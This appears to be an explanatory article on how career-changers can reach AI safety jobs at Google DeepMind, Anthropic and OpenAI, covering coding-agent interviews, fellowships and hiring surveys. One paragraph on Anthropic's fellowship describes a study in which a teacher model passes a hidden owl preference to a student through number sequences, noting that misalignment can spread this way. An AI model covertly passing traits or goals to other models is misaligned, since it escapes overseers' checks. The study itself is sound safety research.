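As a rough guide, DeepMind told would-be research engineers that they would probably get an interview if they could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests. Reproducing a paper means rebuilding its experiments from the published description and checking whether the results match. Software engineers didn't need ML experience, but they needed to have written high-performance code and worked on large shared codebases. DeepMind also waived ML experience for cognitive scientists with a research record in their own field.

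### What coding agents change

An applicant today could hand much of that reproduction to a coding agent. Google DeepMind has adapted its interviews to these tools. In the July 2026 hiring round, Farquhar and Shah allowed unlimited use of coding agents in every engineering interview and expected most people who chose not to use them to fail. Their first interview is short and deliberately hard to practise for, and it includes none of the puzzle-like programming exercises that many technology companies set. A fairly small number of candidates then have about four more interviews.

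This spares a career-changer months of practising puzzles. But a programmer whose employer bans coding agents would need to learn to use them well in their own time.

Anthropic's own engineers already work this way. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic also measured a 45-fold increase in the code each engineer contributed compared with 2024. The headline of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls this a rise in productivity, but the amount of useful work may not have grown as much.

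An outsider could find this encouraging. A backend engineer who has never used PyTorch can ask an agent to write a training script, explain it line by line and fix it when it crashes. The engineer can contribute sooner, and with less knowledge of ML, than in 2021.

But other applicants can use agents to write code too, so coding ability no longer sets an applicant apart. Employers may care more about whether the applicant can tell good work from bad. Suppose an agent builds an evaluation and accidentally includes some of the test questions in the training data, and the model then gets an excellent score. Someone who has done ML research would be suspicious of the score, while a newcomer might report it as a success.

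Remarks by Anthropic's staff mostly support this less encouraging view. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company was hiring more people "with lots and lots of experience" because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder quotes him in *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, a title that is stronger than his remarks. Clark has elsewhere described hiring as a barbell, with senior experts at one end and AI-native people at the other. He also thinks that knowing how to ask the right questions matters more than knowing how to code, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The billionaire Anthropic cofounder who majored in literature*.

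Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is more upbeat about engineers. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that great engineers are "more important than ever" because someone still has to direct the agents and decide what to build. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a conference Anthropic likes generalists who know fields besides engineering, such as design or data science. Neither Clark nor Cherny was talking about safety teams in particular, and Cherny works on a product that Anthropic sells to engineers.

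MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that senior engineers get far more out of coding agents than junior engineers do, because they notice and correct an agent's bad design decisions. Junior engineers often accept the code and end up with a tangled codebase that someone has to rewrite. The interviewees' organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

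Coding agents probably help a programmer with ten years' experience more than they help a beginner, even if neither knows any ML. But ten years of backend work teaches someone to recognise a fragile data pipeline, not a misleading experiment. Research is also exposed to automation. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* covers Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work of building its next models Claude now leads.

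### Anthropic's fellowship

A fellowship gives a career-changer research experience and gives a lab several months to watch them work. Anthropic set up its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with the first group starting in March 2025. It was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety research, whether or not they already knew the subject.

Fellows now spend four months on a project, down from six. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with a mentor, aiming to publish at the end. In one project, fellows used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers developed the same preference, even though they had no apparent connection with owls. This matters for safety because misaligned behaviour can spread between models in the same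 way.

Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that they "don't need a PhD, prior ML experience, or published papers". Applicants for the groups starting in May and July 2026 did have to be fluent in Python, free to work full-time, and already allowed to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic did not sponsor visas for fellows. It paid each fellow $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, and budgeted about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing.

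ML experience still helps. Anthropic listed ML research projects and work with language models among the things strong candidates might have. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* also says that related work experience improves an applicant's chances.

Anthropic has published two sets of fellowship results, and the later set looks worse. In January 2026 it reported that over 80% of fellows in earlier groups had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time job offer. By November more than 200 people had taken part, over 65% had published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows had joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety.

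These figures measure slightly different things. Some people turn down offers, so the share who join will be lower than the share who receive one. A fellow can also finish a paper months before publishing it. There may have been a real decline as well, since the program has grown so much. Even so, the program now produces far more hires than it could at the start. If the 35% applies to all 200 fellows, Anthropic has hired at least 70 of them. Hiring 40% of a pilot group of 15 would have produced about six.

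Anthropic doesn't publish the share of applicants it accepts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of hiring in the field, reports that many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3%. If Anthropic accepted 3% and hired 35% of those accepted, about one applicant in 100 would get a job this way. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the fellows it hired had no ML experience. It mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, but a physicist may have trained many models. In principle, all 70 could have arrived with ML experience. Some might also have got a job at Anthropic without the fellowship.

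### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. The first group started on 14 September 2026 and finishes on 5 February 2027, so there are no results yet. Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and an OpenAI mentor, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

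OpenAI welcomes people from social science, privacy and cybersecurity as well as computer science, and puts "research ability, technical judgment, and execution" ahead of credentials. A social scientist with good published studies could therefore be a strong candidate without any ML experience. A backend engineer who has never done research would struggle to show research ability, even though OpenAI doesn't ask for a degree.

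OpenAI's fellows cannot use its internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) objects that the program keeps outside researchers at arm's length and does nothing to rebuild the safety teams OpenAI has closed, including the Superalignment team, which it dissolved in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Without internal access, a career-changer gets less practice with the tools and code that staff use. Anthropic's fellows face a similar limit, since they also work mainly with public models and other outside tools. The programs differ more clearly on hiring. Anthropic asks for people who would be interested in a full-time job there and reports how many fellows it hires, while OpenAI did not mention jobs when it announced its fellowship.

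Google DeepMind's AGI safety team encourages its members to advise research projects outside the company. Farquhar and Shah write that many of the team's alumni now work full-time on safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Three applicants

Consider three imaginary people who want to move into AI safety:

- The backend engineer has spent ten years building payment systems in Python, always with other programmers, and has never trained a model.
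- The physicist has a PhD, eight published papers and years of writing analysis code, but has never worked as a programmer or in ML.
- The ML engineer has spent six years building software and adapting language models for a retailer, often alongside the company's researchers, but knows little about AI safety.

The table compares them with the labs' stated requirements.

| Route | Backend engineer | Physicist | ML engineer |
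|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic interpretability, research engineer | Meets them | Too little software experience | Meets them |
| Anthropic interpretability, research scientist | No research record | Meets them after some interpretability work | No strong research record |
| Anthropic alignment | No AI research or safety knowledge | No AI research or safety knowledge | Probably meets them after studying safety research |
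| Google DeepMind AGI safety, research engineer | Has not worked with research teams | Meets them if research code counts as software development | Meets them |
| Google DeepMind misuse prevention, research engineer | Meets them | Too little software experience | Meets them |
| OpenAI Alignment Science | No experience with large models | No experience with large models | Probably meets them |
| OpenAI Agent Safety, oversight | Meets them if strong in systems or security | Probably not | Possibly, depending on systems experience |
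| Anthropic Fellows Program | Meets them | Meets them | Meets them |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Little evidence of research ability | Meets them | Depends on the research they can show |

The ML engineer has the most options and the easiest gap to fill, because they can learn the basics of AI safety by reading. The physicist has few options apart from the fellowships, though they could qualify for Anthropic's interpretability scientist job, but only after doing some interpretability work in their spare time.

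The backend engineer qualifies for several jobs, but has to choose between job security and research. Anthropic's interpretability engineers are well paid but may do little research. A fellow does research from the first week, but gives up a permanent job for four months' pay and no promise of anything afterwards. Someone with savings who is sure they want to do research might reasonably choose the fellowship, but anyone who mainly wants to be useful to a safety team should probably try for the engineering job first.

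### Who gets hired

Meeting the requirements only gets an applicant considered. None of the three labs publishes the backgrounds of the people its safety teams hire, so the best outside evidence comes from people who recruit for AI safety organisations.

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people in the field. According to yams, Jones and colleagues, those at the big labs most wanted experienced researchers with a strong ML background who could run one experiment after another. Almost every job there also required very good software skills, because many developers would "risk drowning" in the labs' large codebases. People hired from outside AI safety to run experiments could need six months or more of extra study.

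By late 2025 MATS Research was dividing the labs' safety work into research and getting safety measures into products, which Shah's team does. The product work takes senior software engineering skills, but the labs fill these jobs largely with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. A backend engineer might therefore do well to take an ordinary engineering job at a lab and try to transfer, although this could take years and might never work.

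MATS Research also found that employers trust a recommendation from someone who has worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A bad hire wastes the little time senior researchers have to supervise beginners. A fellowship gives newcomers a mentor who can recommend them. MATS runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's hiring of its own fellows is consistent with the finding.

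Surveys of the wider field are more encouraging, though less so for research. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), several respondents said that a short course or a fellowship can give people with one to three years of relevant experience enough background to be hired, but they did not say this about technical AI research jobs. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Candidates could show this with years of professional experience or a few impressive projects.

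The most detailed data on selection come from MATS's own applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18. MATS (2026) found that in three successive groups, applicants with higher scores on an online programming test were more likely to get in, but the scores were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. Mentors only rated people who had been good enough to get in, so this doesn't show that programming skill is useless. The whole application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the group.

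A rejection from a program like this is therefore weak evidence that someone would be bad at the work. Repeat applicants to MATS did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages.
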